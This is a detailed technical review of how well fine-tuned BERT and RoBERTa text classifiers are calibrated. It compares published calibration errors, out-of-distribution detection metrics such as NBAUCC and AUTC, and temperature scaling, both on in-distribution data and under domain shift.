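NBAUCC = (1/M) Σᵢ F₁(i · τ_upper / M), for i from 1 to M

Here τ_upper is the highest threshold allowed and M is the number of thresholds, which they set to 50. F₁(τ) scores the detector that flags every text with a confidence below τ:

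F₁ = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

They illustrate it with two models and four texts, two in-distribution and two out-of-distribution.

| Model | In-distribution confidence | Out-of-distribution confidence | AUROC | NBAUCC, τ_upper = 1 | NBAUCC, τ_upper = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.85 | 1 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Well calibrated | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.15 | 1 | 0.845 | 0.773 |

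Both models rank the four texts perfectly. For the miscalibrated model, any threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 separates the two pairs, but no threshold up to 0.5 flags any text, so its last score is 0. For the other model, F₁ is 0 at thresholds up to 0.10. It is two thirds at thresholds above 0.10 and up to 0.15, where the detector flags only one of the two out-of-distribution texts, and 1 at higher thresholds up to the limit of 0.5.

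The example from Kong and colleagues contains some slips, none of which affects their argument. The appendix text swaps the two models and describes the miscalibrated one as better calibrated, though the table beside it labels them correctly. The published formula gives 0.767 with 50 thresholds and 0.773 with 25. The paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve, a related score, of 0.417 for both models. Perfect separation should give 1, and 0.417 is the result when the ranking is reversed.

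A model can therefore be badly overconfident on unfamiliar text and still detect it very well. Whether the overconfidence matters depends on how the threshold is set. A developer with examples of familiar and unfamiliar text could set the threshold at 0.87, and the overconfident model would separate the two without error. A shop that sends every message with a confidence below 0.5 to a person would catch none of the unfamiliar texts with that model, but all of them with the other model.

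### Problems with NBAUCC

Kong and colleagues prefer an upper threshold of 0.5 to one of 1, arguing that a calibrated model should give unfamiliar text low confidence, so detecting it shouldn't require a high threshold. This supports an upper threshold below 1, but not 0.5 in particular, and the choice can change which method scores higher. Kong and colleagues compared two training methods on newsgroup posts, with film-review sentences as the unfamiliar text. One method penalizes confident outputs, and the other, label smoothing, trains on targets that give the wrong classes a small share of the probability. On a scale of 0 to 100, the penalty scored higher with an upper threshold of 0.5 (47.0 against 41.1), and label smoothing scored slightly higher with an upper threshold of 1 (55.2 against 54.2).

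A limit of 0.5 also rules out two-class tasks, because confidence can't fall below 0.5 and every sentiment classifier would score 0. With eight classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.125, so the first twelve of the fifty thresholds flag nothing and the score can't exceed 76. With 134 classes, it can reach 100. Scores are therefore not comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes.

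F₁ also depends on the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar texts in the test set, unlike AUROC and FAR95. For example, a detector that catches 80% of unfamiliar texts and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones would get an F₁ of 0.82 on one of Kong and colleagues' test sets, which has 60,000 familiar texts and 38,000 unfamiliar ones. It would get 0.73 on another, which has 48,000 familiar texts and 12,000 unfamiliar ones.

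A more serious problem is that a classifier can score well on NBAUCC by giving every text low confidence. A very high temperature does this by bringing every confidence down to just above 1/K. In one set-up, the 60,000 familiar texts are questions on ten topics, so 1/K is 0.10, and the unfamiliar texts are 38,000 Yelp reviews. Thresholds up to 0.10 would flag nothing, while each of the other forty would flag every text and give an F₁ of 0.56. The NBAUCC would be 44.7, compared with 29.4 for the best method Kong and colleagues tested. By the same calculation, this classifier would beat their best result in four of their six set-ups. Its ECE on the familiar questions would be about 62 points, so the problem would be visible in the ECE figures they report alongside NBAUCC.

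Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a score that avoids both the upper limit and this loophole. Their Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC) averages the detector's two error rates, false alarms and misses, over all thresholds from 0 to 1. When the detector flags low confidence, the result simplifies to

AUTC = ½ (1 − mean in-distribution confidence + mean out-of-distribution confidence)

A lower AUTC is better. The two models in the four-text example get 0.45 and 0.10, and the classifier that is unsure of everything gets 0.5, no better than a random detector. But AUTC depends only on the difference between mean confidence on familiar text and mean confidence on unfamiliar text. A classifier that averages 0.99 on familiar text and 0.79 on unfamiliar text gets 0.40, and so does one that averages 0.60 and 0.40. Only the mean confidence on unfamiliar text shows that the first classifier is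 much more overconfident there.

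## How overconfident are BERT and RoBERTa on in-distribution benchmarks?

On text from the same source and classes as the training data, published calibration errors for fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa range from well under 1 point to about 12. Desai and Durrett measured an ECE of 2.5 to 2.7 points for BERT and 1.8 to 2.3 for RoBERTa, and concluded that both models were calibrated. Kong and colleagues measured 6.7 to 11.6 points for BERT and called the miscalibration severe. Both groups fine-tuned the 110-million-parameter BERT with standard methods and averaged five runs, so the difference probably comes from the tasks, the amount of data or training details.

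### Nine set-ups

Desai and Durrett chose tasks in which the classifier compares short texts: sentence inference (SNLI), Quora question pairs (QQP) and the choice of a continuation (SWAG). They trained for at most three epochs (passes over the training data) and used a development set to decide whether to stop sooner.

Kong and colleagues classified newsgroup posts, scientific articles from Web of Science and questions from Yahoo Answers by topic. They ran each experiment once with all the topics and once with some left out of training to serve as unseen classes. Training lasted up to ten epochs, or five on Yahoo Answers.

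The table gives BERT's results. The SNLI, QQP and SWAG rows come from Desai and Durrett, and the other six from Kong and colleagues.

| Dataset | Classes | Training texts | Maximum epochs | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3 | 549,368 | 3 | 90.0 | 2.54 | 26% |
| QQP | 2 | 363,871 | 3 | 90.3 | 2.71 | 28% |
| SWAG | 4 | 73,547 | 3 | 79.4 | 2.49 | 12% |
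| Newsgroups, 15 topics | 15 | 7,010 | 10 | 87.4 | 9.24 | 73% |
| Newsgroups, all | 20 | 9,051 | 10 | 84.6 | 11.61 | 75% |
| Web of Science, 100 fields | 100 | 16,794 | 10 | 81.9 | 6.81 | 38% |
| Web of Science, all | 134 | 22,552 | 10 | 79.4 | 6.74 | 33% |
| Yahoo, 8 topics | 8 | 16,000 | 5 | 73.6 | 10.11 | 38% |
| Yahoo, all | 10 | 20,000 | 5 | 71.9 | 10.54 | 37% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate, and the column shows how close each classifier could be to that limit. If a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, the column also gives the share of its errors beyond the number its confidence implied. Under that assumption, BERT's confidence implied about 365 errors on the 4,923 SNLI test pairs, but it made about 490. On the 5,833 posts from the 15 newsgroups, its confidence implied about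 195 errors, but it made about 730.

By this measure, the newsgroup results are the outliers and best fit the description "severe". The Web of Science and Yahoo results are much closer to those for SNLI and QQP.

Desai and Durrett's figures are also less stable than their two decimal places suggest. They split each official development set in half, tested on one half, and reported results for the other in an appendix. On the Quora pairs, BERT's ECE was 2.71 on the test half and 4.68 on the other half. Each half has about 20,000 pairs, so the random choice of pairs would change accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The two sets of figures may come from different training runs. But 4.68 is still two points below the lowest figure in Kong and colleagues, so this instability can't explain the disagreement.

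### Comparisons with older networks

Desai and Durrett compared BERT and RoBERTa with two older networks for sentence pairs, Decomposable Attention (382,000 parameters) and ESIM (4 million). Both older networks start from ready-made word vectors but were not themselves pre-trained on running text. The table shows ECE in points, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | SNLI | QQP | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
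| Decomposable Attention | 1.02 (84.6%) | 3.37 (85.9%) | 5.98 (46.8%) |
| ESIM | 1.33 (88.3%) | 3.65 (87.8%) | 7.01 (52.1%) |
| BERT | 2.54 (90.0%) | 2.71 (90.3%) | 2.49 (79.4%) |
| RoBERTa | 1.93 (91.2%) | 2.33 (91.1%) | 1.76 (82.5%) |

On SNLI both older networks have a lower ECE than BERT. On QQP and SWAG they have a higher one, although SWAG is an uneven contest because ESIM gets barely half the questions right. In Kong and colleagues' comparison with a small convolutional network on the 15 newsgroups, BERT did much worse, with an ECE of 9.5 points against 4.0. (The 9.5 comes from their opening illustration, and their main results give 9.24.)

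Neither paper sets an ECE threshold above which a model counts as miscalibrated, so each paper's conclusion depends on the networks it used for comparison. BERT's ECE was mostly lower than theirs in one paper and much higher in the other.

Kong and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to over-parameterization. They argue that a very large network trained on few labelled examples can easily overfit and become too sure of its predictions. The number of parameters can't be the whole cause, because Desai and Durrett's BERT was the same size and still had a lower ECE than ESIM on two of three tasks. The ratio of parameters to labelled examples could still matter.

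The finding that RoBERTa is better calibrated than BERT has held up relatively well. Xiao and colleagues found that RoBERTa had lower in-domain expected calibration error (ECE) than BERT on all three of their tasks. XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa also did better than BERT, and they suggest that a larger pre-training corpus may help. RoBERTa is also usually more accurate, which leaves less room for its confidence to exceed its accuracy.

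### Which way do the small errors go?

The temperatures that Desai and Durrett fitted show that most of the models' small calibration errors were overconfidence. They tried temperatures in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that gave the lowest calibration error on the development data.

| Model | SNLI | QQP | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.20 | 1.34 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.10 |

Five of the six fitted temperatures, all but the one for BERT on SWAG, are above 1, which indicates overconfidence. In those five cases, dividing the logits by the temperature removed between 55% and 64% of the ECE on the test data. On a two-way choice such as QQP, a temperature of 1.34 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.90.

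The models that Desai and Durrett called calibrated were slightly overconfident on at least two of the three tasks. The reliability diagram in Kong and colleagues' paper also shows BERT's accuracy below its confidence, so the two 2020 papers disagree much more about the size of the error than about its direction.

Recent temperatures are similar or a little higher. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) reports values between 1.32 and 1.52 for twelve fine-tuned encoders. Three of them are RoBERTa models that differ only in their random seed, and all three were overconfident by a similar amount, with temperatures of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.45.

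### Accuracy and the number of classes

Lower accuracy probably isn't the main reason for Kong and colleagues' higher ECEs, although their tasks were mostly harder and a model that makes more mistakes has more room for overconfidence. In the table of BERT results, accuracy was 79.40% on both SWAG and the full Web of Science set, but ECE was 2.49 on SWAG and 6.74 on Web of Science. Within Kong and colleagues' results, the newsgroup classifiers were more accurate than the Web of Science ones but had higher ECEs.

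The number of classes doesn't seem to explain the differences in ECE on its own. Desai and Durrett's tasks have two to four classes and Kong and colleagues' have 8 to 134, but the 134-class task has the lowest ECE of the six topic tasks. ECE can also be high with only two classes. In *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on eight GLUE tasks. Its ECE was 11.5 points on CoLA, where the model judges whether or not a sentence is acceptable English, nearly the same as BERT's 11.6 on twenty newsgroups.

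These comparisons weaken both explanations but don't test them, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Kong and colleagues' reduced datasets come closer to a test. Leaving out five newsgroups lowered ECE by 2.4 points, and leaving out 34 scientific fields changed it by less than 0.1. But each removal also shrank the training set and made the task easier, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

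### Training-set size

SNLI has 78 times as many training examples as the 15 newsgroups, and even SWAG has more than three times as many as the largest set used by Kong and colleagues. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of training-set size directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and BERT on three datasets, first with all the training texts and then with a tenth of them. The datasets included TREC, in which questions are classified by type, and SST-2, in which sentences from film reviews are classified by sentiment.

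| Dataset | Classes | Full training set | RoBERTa ECE, all data | RoBERTa ECE, 10% | BERT ECE, all data | BERT ECE, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 4,900 | 2.41 | 4.08 | 2.44 | 4.43 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 7,000 | 4.13 | 7.42 | 5.19 | 9.49 |
| Newsgroups | 20 | 9,100 | 9.51 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 10.90 |

ECE rose by 0.9 to 4.3 points in all six comparisons when the data shrank. The full-data ECE for BERT on newsgroups is also close to the 11.61 that Kong and colleagues reported, so a second group has reproduced their most striking result.

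The experiment doesn't separate calibration from accuracy, though. With a tenth of the newsgroup posts, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 73.8%. Its ECE rose slightly, but fell from 69% to 42% as a share of its error rate. On SST-2, that share rose from 59% to 76%. Part of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the larger number of mistakes. Kim and colleagues also trained for ten epochs in both conditions, so the models trained on the smaller sets received only a tenth as many weight updates.

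Training set size doesn't explain the differences between the three datasets either. All three are small, and the newsgroups dataset has both the largest training set and the highest ECE.

A large training set does not guarantee a low ECE. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal's RoBERTa had an ECE of 6.3 points on MNLI, an inference task with 392,702 training pairs. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports an irregular pattern at much smaller sizes. The encoder's ECE was 9.6 points with 10% of the training rows and 4.1 with 20%. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the rows and by 6.6 with all of them. These results are weak evidence about raw overconfidence because the training software had already fitted a temperature, using only 14 examples at the smallest size. The differences were also about as large as those between random seeds.

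Neither 2020 paper varied the size of the training set, though Kong and colleagues had enough data to do so. They used 2,000 of the 140,000 training questions available per topic in Yahoo Answers. The effect of size has been tested below about 9,000 examples, so using it to explain the gap between SNLI and the newsgroups is an extrapolation.

### Number of epochs

A model trained for ten epochs can fit its training labels more closely than one trained for three. But with the reported batch sizes, three epochs on SNLI come to about 103,000 updates, while ten epochs on the 15 newsgroups come to only about 2,200. So if longer training is responsible for the overconfidence, the cause must be repetition of the same few texts.

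Several experiments have followed calibration during training. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) shows that RoBERTa's test ECE rises during fine-tuning on GLUE tasks as the model reaches high accuracy. When Kim and colleagues trained on a tenth of the texts, the cross-entropy loss on test data fell at first and then rose again on all three of their datasets. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Chen, Yuan and colleagues varied six factors, including the number of training steps and training samples. They concluded that pre-trained models don't learn to become calibrated during training.

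There is direct evidence that further training can worsen calibration on a given dataset. But in Kong and colleagues' experiments, the Yahoo models had higher ECEs than the Web of Science models, even though they trained for at most five epochs and the Web of Science models for up to ten. The Yahoo models also used a lower learning rate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of epochs.

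The TREC result shows how a low ECE can mislead. After ten epochs on 4,900 questions, BERT had an ECE of 2.44, lower than on SNLI, but it got only 2.8% of the test questions wrong. Its ECE was therefore 88% of its error rate, compared with 26% on SNLI, and its confidence may have implied almost no errors. Some of that ECE is probably noise, because the test set has only 500 questions. Still, BERT's ECE was at least 59% of its error rate on all three of Kim and colleagues' full datasets, which is similar to the newsgroup results in Kong and colleagues.

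The most plausible main cause of the disagreement is training for many epochs on few labelled texts. This is an inference from separate experiments on dataset size and training length. Neither 2020 paper includes a direct test, which would fine-tune BERT on 7,000 SNLI pairs for three epochs and for ten, then do the same with a much larger set.

### The same questions, a different result

Dataset differences can't fully explain the differences in ECE, because two groups obtained different ECEs on the same task. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal evaluated RoBERTa-base on QQP, as Desai and Durrett did, followed their method of splitting the validation data, and also computed ECE with ten bins. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 91.0% and 91.1%, but Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal reported an ECE of 4.2 points, while Desai and Durrett reported 2.33.

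Binning doesn't explain the two-point difference, since Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal recomputed their ECE with 15 and 50 bins and got 4.2 each time. On RTE, a much smaller inference task, using 50 bins raised ECE from 5.5 to 11.2. That leaves the fine-tuning. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal trained each model once and kept most of the default settings of a standard software library. Desai and Durrett averaged five runs and left out settings that they thought made fine-tuning brittle, such as a learning rate that declines over time. Either the number of runs or the settings could account for the two points, which are more than a quarter of the gap between the average BERT results in the two founding papers.

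Across all eight GLUE tasks, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal found an average ECE of 5.8 points, about halfway between the figures in the two founding papers. They concluded that fine-tuned models are usually not calibrated without correction. The average deserves some caution because it weights tiny test sets the same as large ones, but ECE was 6.3 on MNLI and 4.2 on QQP, which both have hundreds of thousands of training pairs.

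### Low errors in recent work

Some fine-tuned models have very low calibration error. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) includes a small calibration check of a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa that distinguishes human-written from machine-written text. Its ECE was 0.2 points on both scientific papers and news, 0.6 on Reddit posts and 3.3 on Yelp reviews. A very accurate classifier easily reaches such low values, but they show that fine-tuned RoBERTa does not always have a large ECE.

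A model can also have a low ECE while relying on keywords and other surface cues, which is known as shortcut learning. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) compared calibration with shortcut learning in several pre-trained models and found that those that looked well calibrated often relied more on shortcuts. Their in-distribution ECE can still be correct, because a cue that works in the training data usually works on test data from the same source. But a good result on SNLI is a poor basis for trusting the same model's confidence on data from other sources.

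### What later papers say about the 2020 results

Desai and Durrett's main result on in-domain text was that the models are calibrated, but later papers sometimes cite them for nearly the opposite conclusion. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* lists their paper among four that it says show BERT-style models to be "poorly calibrated, often suffering from overconfidence". The claim of overconfidence is easier to defend, given the temperatures above 1 and the larger errors they found on text from new domains. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) more accurately describes BERT and RoBERTa as less miscalibrated than the image classifiers tested in 2017, but with room to improve.

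*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes BERT-family models as moderately well calibrated without correction and attributes this to the cross-entropy loss, a proper scoring rule. But it adds that modern networks can become overconfident after training. This can happen because the loss rewards accurate probabilities on the training texts. A large network can eventually classify almost all of those correctly, so it can learn to be more confident than its accuracy on new texts justifies.

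By contrast, Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues (2025) say in *AdUE* that models fine-tuned through small added modules are often overconfident. They tested RoBERTa and three other models on five datasets, including the newsgroups, but measured only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. RoBERTa's ordinary confidence had an AUROC of 84.8% on the newsgroups, but AUROC doesn't show whether confidence was too high. They acknowledge that their main measure doesn't assess calibration directly.

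## What happens when the domain changes and the labels stay the same?

Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa usually have a larger expected calibration error (ECE) on text from a new source than on text like their training data, even when the classes are the same. In the three shifts that Desai and Durrett tested, BERT's ECE rose from about 2.5 points to between 7 and 13. How much ECE rises depends on whether confidence falls along with accuracy, and in one of the three shifts confidence probably rose instead.

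### Three shifts and four networks

Desai and Durrett wanted tasks where accuracy would fall substantially in a new domain, so they avoided sentiment analysis, a common choice in earlier work. They trained classifiers on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and tested them on MNLI, which covers many kinds of speech and writing. They also trained on Quora question pairs (QQP) and tested on pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB), and trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSWAG, a harder set of four-way choices between continuations. None of the models trained on text from the new sources.

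The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives each model's ECE on the new text as a share of its error rate.

| Shift | Model | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | ECE, original | ECE, new | ECE ÷ error rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | Decomposable Attention | 84.6 | 57.1 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 20% |
| | ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 1.3 | 12.8 | 33% |
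| | BERT | 90.0 | 73.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 27% |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 17% |
| QQP to TwitterPPDB | Decomposable Attention | 85.9 | 83.4 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 59% |
| | ESIM | 87.8 | 84.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 52% |
| | BERT | 90.3 | 87.6 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 69% |
| | RoBERTa | 91.1 | 86.7 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 72% |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | Decomposable Attention | 46.8 | 32.5 | 6.0 | 40.4 | 60% |
| | ESIM | 52.1 | 32.1 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 29% |
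| | BERT | 79.4 | 34.5 | 2.5 | 12.6 | 19% |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5 | 41.7 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 20% |

ECE rose in all twelve comparisons. Desai and Durrett emphasize the advantage of the pre-trained models, which had lower ECEs than both older networks on MNLI and HellaSWAG. The gap is widest on HellaSWAG, where Decomposable Attention's ECE of 40.4 is more than three times RoBERTa's. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that image classifiers fine-tuned from pre-trained models were also better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch.

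The advantage doesn't extend to the tweets. ESIM had the lowest ECE there, and RoBERTa's ECE was slightly higher than BERT's, which happened on none of the other five test sets. On MNLI, BERT's lower ECE is also partly due to its accuracy. BERT was 16 points more accurate than Decomposable Attention, but its ECE was a larger share of its error rate (27% against 20%). RoBERTa was more accurate than both models, and its ECE was a smaller share of its error rate.

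### More models, and ordinary reviews

Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with more models and included a shift between two kinds of review, which is closer to everyday text classification.

| Task | Training source | New source | Classes | Training texts | New test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDb film reviews | Yelp restaurant reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Inference | MNLI | SNLI | 3 | 392,702 | 4,923 |
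| Choice of continuation | SWAG | HellaSWAG | 4 | 73,546 | 5,021 |

They fine-tuned five models of similar size: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. For each model and dataset, they tuned the learning rate on validation data, trained for up to five epochs, and averaged six runs with different random seeds. For natural language inference, they shifted from varied text to image captions, the reverse of Desai and Durrett's shift.

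All five models were worse calibrated out of domain. XLNet, which is pre-trained to predict words in a shuffled order, had the largest increase in ECE. ELECTRA, which is pre-trained to spot words that another network has replaced, had the lowest or close to the lowest ECE on every task, before and after the shift. Otherwise the models kept roughly the same ranking.

Xiao and colleagues also found that models with higher error rates on new text tended to have higher ECEs. We would expect this if confidence falls less than accuracy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they note that their models still predicted well on the Yelp reviews and SNLI. They didn't study how calibration changes with the degree of shift, so their experiment doesn't show how different new text has to be before confidence becomes misleading.

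### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

Desai and Durrett don't report average confidence, but their figures limit what it could be, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. On MNLI, BERT had an accuracy of 73.52% and an ECE of 7.03 points, so its average confidence was at most 80.55%. If BERT was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was exactly 80.55%. The next table uses this assumption for both models.

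| Shift | Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Average confidence | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | BERT | −16.5 | 92.6% to 80.6% | −12.0 |
| | RoBERTa | −12.4 | 93.2% to 82.4% | −10.8 |
| QQP to TwitterPPDB | BERT | −2.6 | 93.0% to 96.1% | +3.2 |
| | RoBERTa | −4.4 | 93.4% to 96.3% | +2.8 |
| SWAG to HellaSWAG | BERT | −44.9 | 81.9% to 47.1% | −34.8 |
| | RoBERTa | −40.8 | 84.2% to 53.6% | −30.6 |

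The assumption that the models are overconfident is weakest for BERT on SWAG, where the fitted temperature gave no sign of overconfidence. The evidence supports this assumption better on text from the new domains. Desai and Durrett applied the temperatures they had fitted on the original domains to the new text. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell in the five cases where this lowered confidence and rose in the one case where it slightly raised confidence.

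On MNLI and HellaSWAG, confidence probably dropped by around three quarters as much as accuracy, or more. Both models were less confident on the harder text, but not by enough to match their drop in accuracy.

On the tweets, by contrast, BERT's accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but its ECE rose by 5.8. If its confidence had stayed the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy could have grown by at most 2.6 points, so BERT was probably more confident on the tweets than on the Quora questions it was trained to classify. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that calibration can get worse under shift even when a model keeps part of its accuracy, and BERT's results on the tweets are a clear example.

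Different labelling rules may be part of the problem. Two questions match in QQP if they mean the same thing, whereas two tweets count as paraphrases in TwitterPPDB if they share a link, according to Desai and Durrett. Two people can link to the same article and write different things about it. A classifier that confidently answered "not a paraphrase" for such a pair would be counted wrong, although it might be right by QQP's standard. I expect some mismatch like this in most shifts of this kind, since new datasets rarely have identical labelling rules.

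A second paraphrase dataset gives a similar result. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal trained RoBERTa on QQP and tested it on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs from news. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 68.1%, and ECE rose from 4.2 to 22.9 points. When they trained it on MRPC and tested it on QQP, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 68.3% and ECE rose from 5.2 to 19.5 points. On the same assumption as before, average confidence fell by only about 4 points in both cases. The MRPC test set has only about 200 pairs, but these changes are too large to be due to chance.

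Chen and colleagues measured average confidence directly, so their results don't depend on that assumption. They trained T5, a related pre-trained model that generates text, on MNLI and tested it on two inference datasets designed to be difficult for such models.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE (points) | Average confidence when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5 | 94.9 | 8.4 | 84.1 |
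| HANS | 55.1 | 92.4 | 37.3 | 90.3 |
| ANLI | 31.3 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 86.4 |

On HANS, accuracy fell by 31 points and confidence by 2.5. HANS contains sentence pairs on which shortcuts such as matching words give the wrong answer. When a model relies on a shortcut, its confidence doesn't depend on whether the shortcut works. In all three rows, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so underconfident bins contributed almost nothing.

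### The temperatures the new text needed

Desai and Durrett also report the temperature that suited each dataset, including the new ones.

| Model | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 2.91 | 0.99 | 3.61 |
| RoBERTa | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 2.79 | 1.10 | 2.77 |

These temperature differences have a large effect on confidence. On a two-way choice, BERT's Quora temperature of 1.34 lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.97, while its tweet temperature of 2.91 lowers it to 0.83. On a four-way choice, a temperature of 3.61 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to about 0.45 if the remaining probability is split equally among the other three options.

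These temperatures appear to come from labelled examples of the new text, so a developer wouldn't have them in advance. They are useful for diagnosis because they show how overconfident the models were.

Desai and Durrett suggest that the size of the temperature may be closely related to the degree of shift. That depends on how shift is measured, because the fall in accuracy is a poor guide to how much correction a classifier needs. BERT's accuracy fell by 16.5 points on MNLI and by only 2.6 points on the tweets, but it needed a temperature of 1.41 for MNLI and 2.91 for the tweets.

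### Why HellaSWAG is a special case

SWAG and HellaSWAG are multiple-choice tests whose options change with every question, so the network can't learn a fixed class such as "delivery" or "billing". Results from these datasets may not carry over to a classifier that sorts messages by topic.

HellaSWAG is also adversarial, so it is better evidence about a worst case than about a typical new domain. Desai and Durrett explain that its examples exploit statistical biases in pre-trained models, so it tests how these models behave when their usual cues mislead them. When a shop starts receiving messages from a new country, the text changes, but nobody has selected the messages to defeat the shop's classifier.

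All four networks performed close to chance in the new domain, with accuracies between 32% and 42%, where guessing would score 25%. When accuracy is this low, ECE mostly reflects how confident a network remains. If the networks were overconfident at every confidence level, Decomposable Attention's average confidence was about 73%, although it answered less than a third of the questions correctly, and BERT's was about 47%.

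The HellaSWAG figures also differ sharply between the half of the development set that Desai and Durrett used for their main results and the other half.

| New test set | BERT ECE, main half | BERT ECE, other half | RoBERTa ECE, main half | RoBERTa ECE, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 7.0 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| TwitterPPDB | 8.5 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| HellaSWAG | 12.6 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 5.7 |

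On the other half of HellaSWAG, BERT's ECE was slightly lower than on SWAG. RoBERTa's accuracy was 59.0% on that half and 41.7% on the main half. Each half has about 5,000 questions, so a random split would produce a difference of about one percentage point. Desai and Durrett don't say that they split the data at random, and the two halves may contain different kinds of text.

The temperature of 3.61 is unlikely to have come from the half with the low ECE. BERT's confidence on that half was already close to its accuracy of 38%, and dividing the logits by 3.61 would have lowered that confidence to around 30%. The temperature fits the main test half much better, which is another reason to treat it as an after-the-fact diagnosis.

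### When calibration error falls on new text

ECE usually rises in a new domain, but Chen and colleagues found that it falls when the original dataset is harder and the model is more accurate on the new one. A model that makes fewer errors has less room to be overconfident.

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, then tested it on comments from about 50 news sites. They averaged the results of ten runs.

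| Measure | Wikipedia | News sites |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments in the dataset | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| ECE (points) | 2.45 | 1.28 |
| Brier score | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| AUROC for toxicity | 97.3% | 78.0% |

Accuracy, ECE and the Brier score all improved, but the classifier became much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, with its AUROC falling by 19 points. Kivlichan and colleagues attribute the apparent improvement to the rarity of toxic comments. Labeling every comment on the news sites harmless would be about 97.5% accurate, which is better than BERT.

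BERT's ECE was 32% of its error rate on Wikipedia and 34% on the news sites, so it fell almost in proportion to the error rate. The lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that BERT's confidence became more trustworthy. Anyone comparing domains needs the share of each class as well as accuracy and ECE.

A low ECE can also come from a classifier that has learned almost nothing. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal trained RoBERTa on WNLI, a very small inference dataset, and tested it on three others. The model's ECEs were 1.2, 3.1 and 16.2 points, with accuracies of 50.1%, 48.2% and 35.1%. In each case accuracy and ECE add up to 51.3%, which suggests that the model gave nearly every text a confidence of about 51%, so that its ECE depended only on how often its guesses were right.

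These results also affect the average ECE across the eleven shifts, which was 19.3 points, compared with 5.8 on the original tasks. Average accuracy across the shifts was 53.5%, mostly on two-way choices. Some shifts pair tasks that are only loosely the same, such as judging whether a sentence answers a question and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average is good evidence that confidence can stay far too high when a model fails, but it overstates the effect of changing only the source of the text.

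### Recent measurements

The inference shift still produces sizeable calibration errors in newer work. *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) reports an ECE of 10.2 points for RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and tested on SNLI. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Three alternatives designed to give better uncertainty estimates had ECEs between 5.3 and 7.6. Desai and Durrett found a much lower ECE of 3.6 for the smaller RoBERTa, but they trained on SNLI, tested on MNLI and updated all the weights, so the difference doesn't show that calibration has worsened.

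A shift can also occur within a single dataset when one group of texts differs from the rest. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compares comments that mention an identity group with background comments. The gap between confidence and accuracy was small on the background comments and much larger on those that mention an identity group, although the small size of these groups makes their calibration curves noisy. An ECE for the whole dataset can hide this difference if most comments are background comments.

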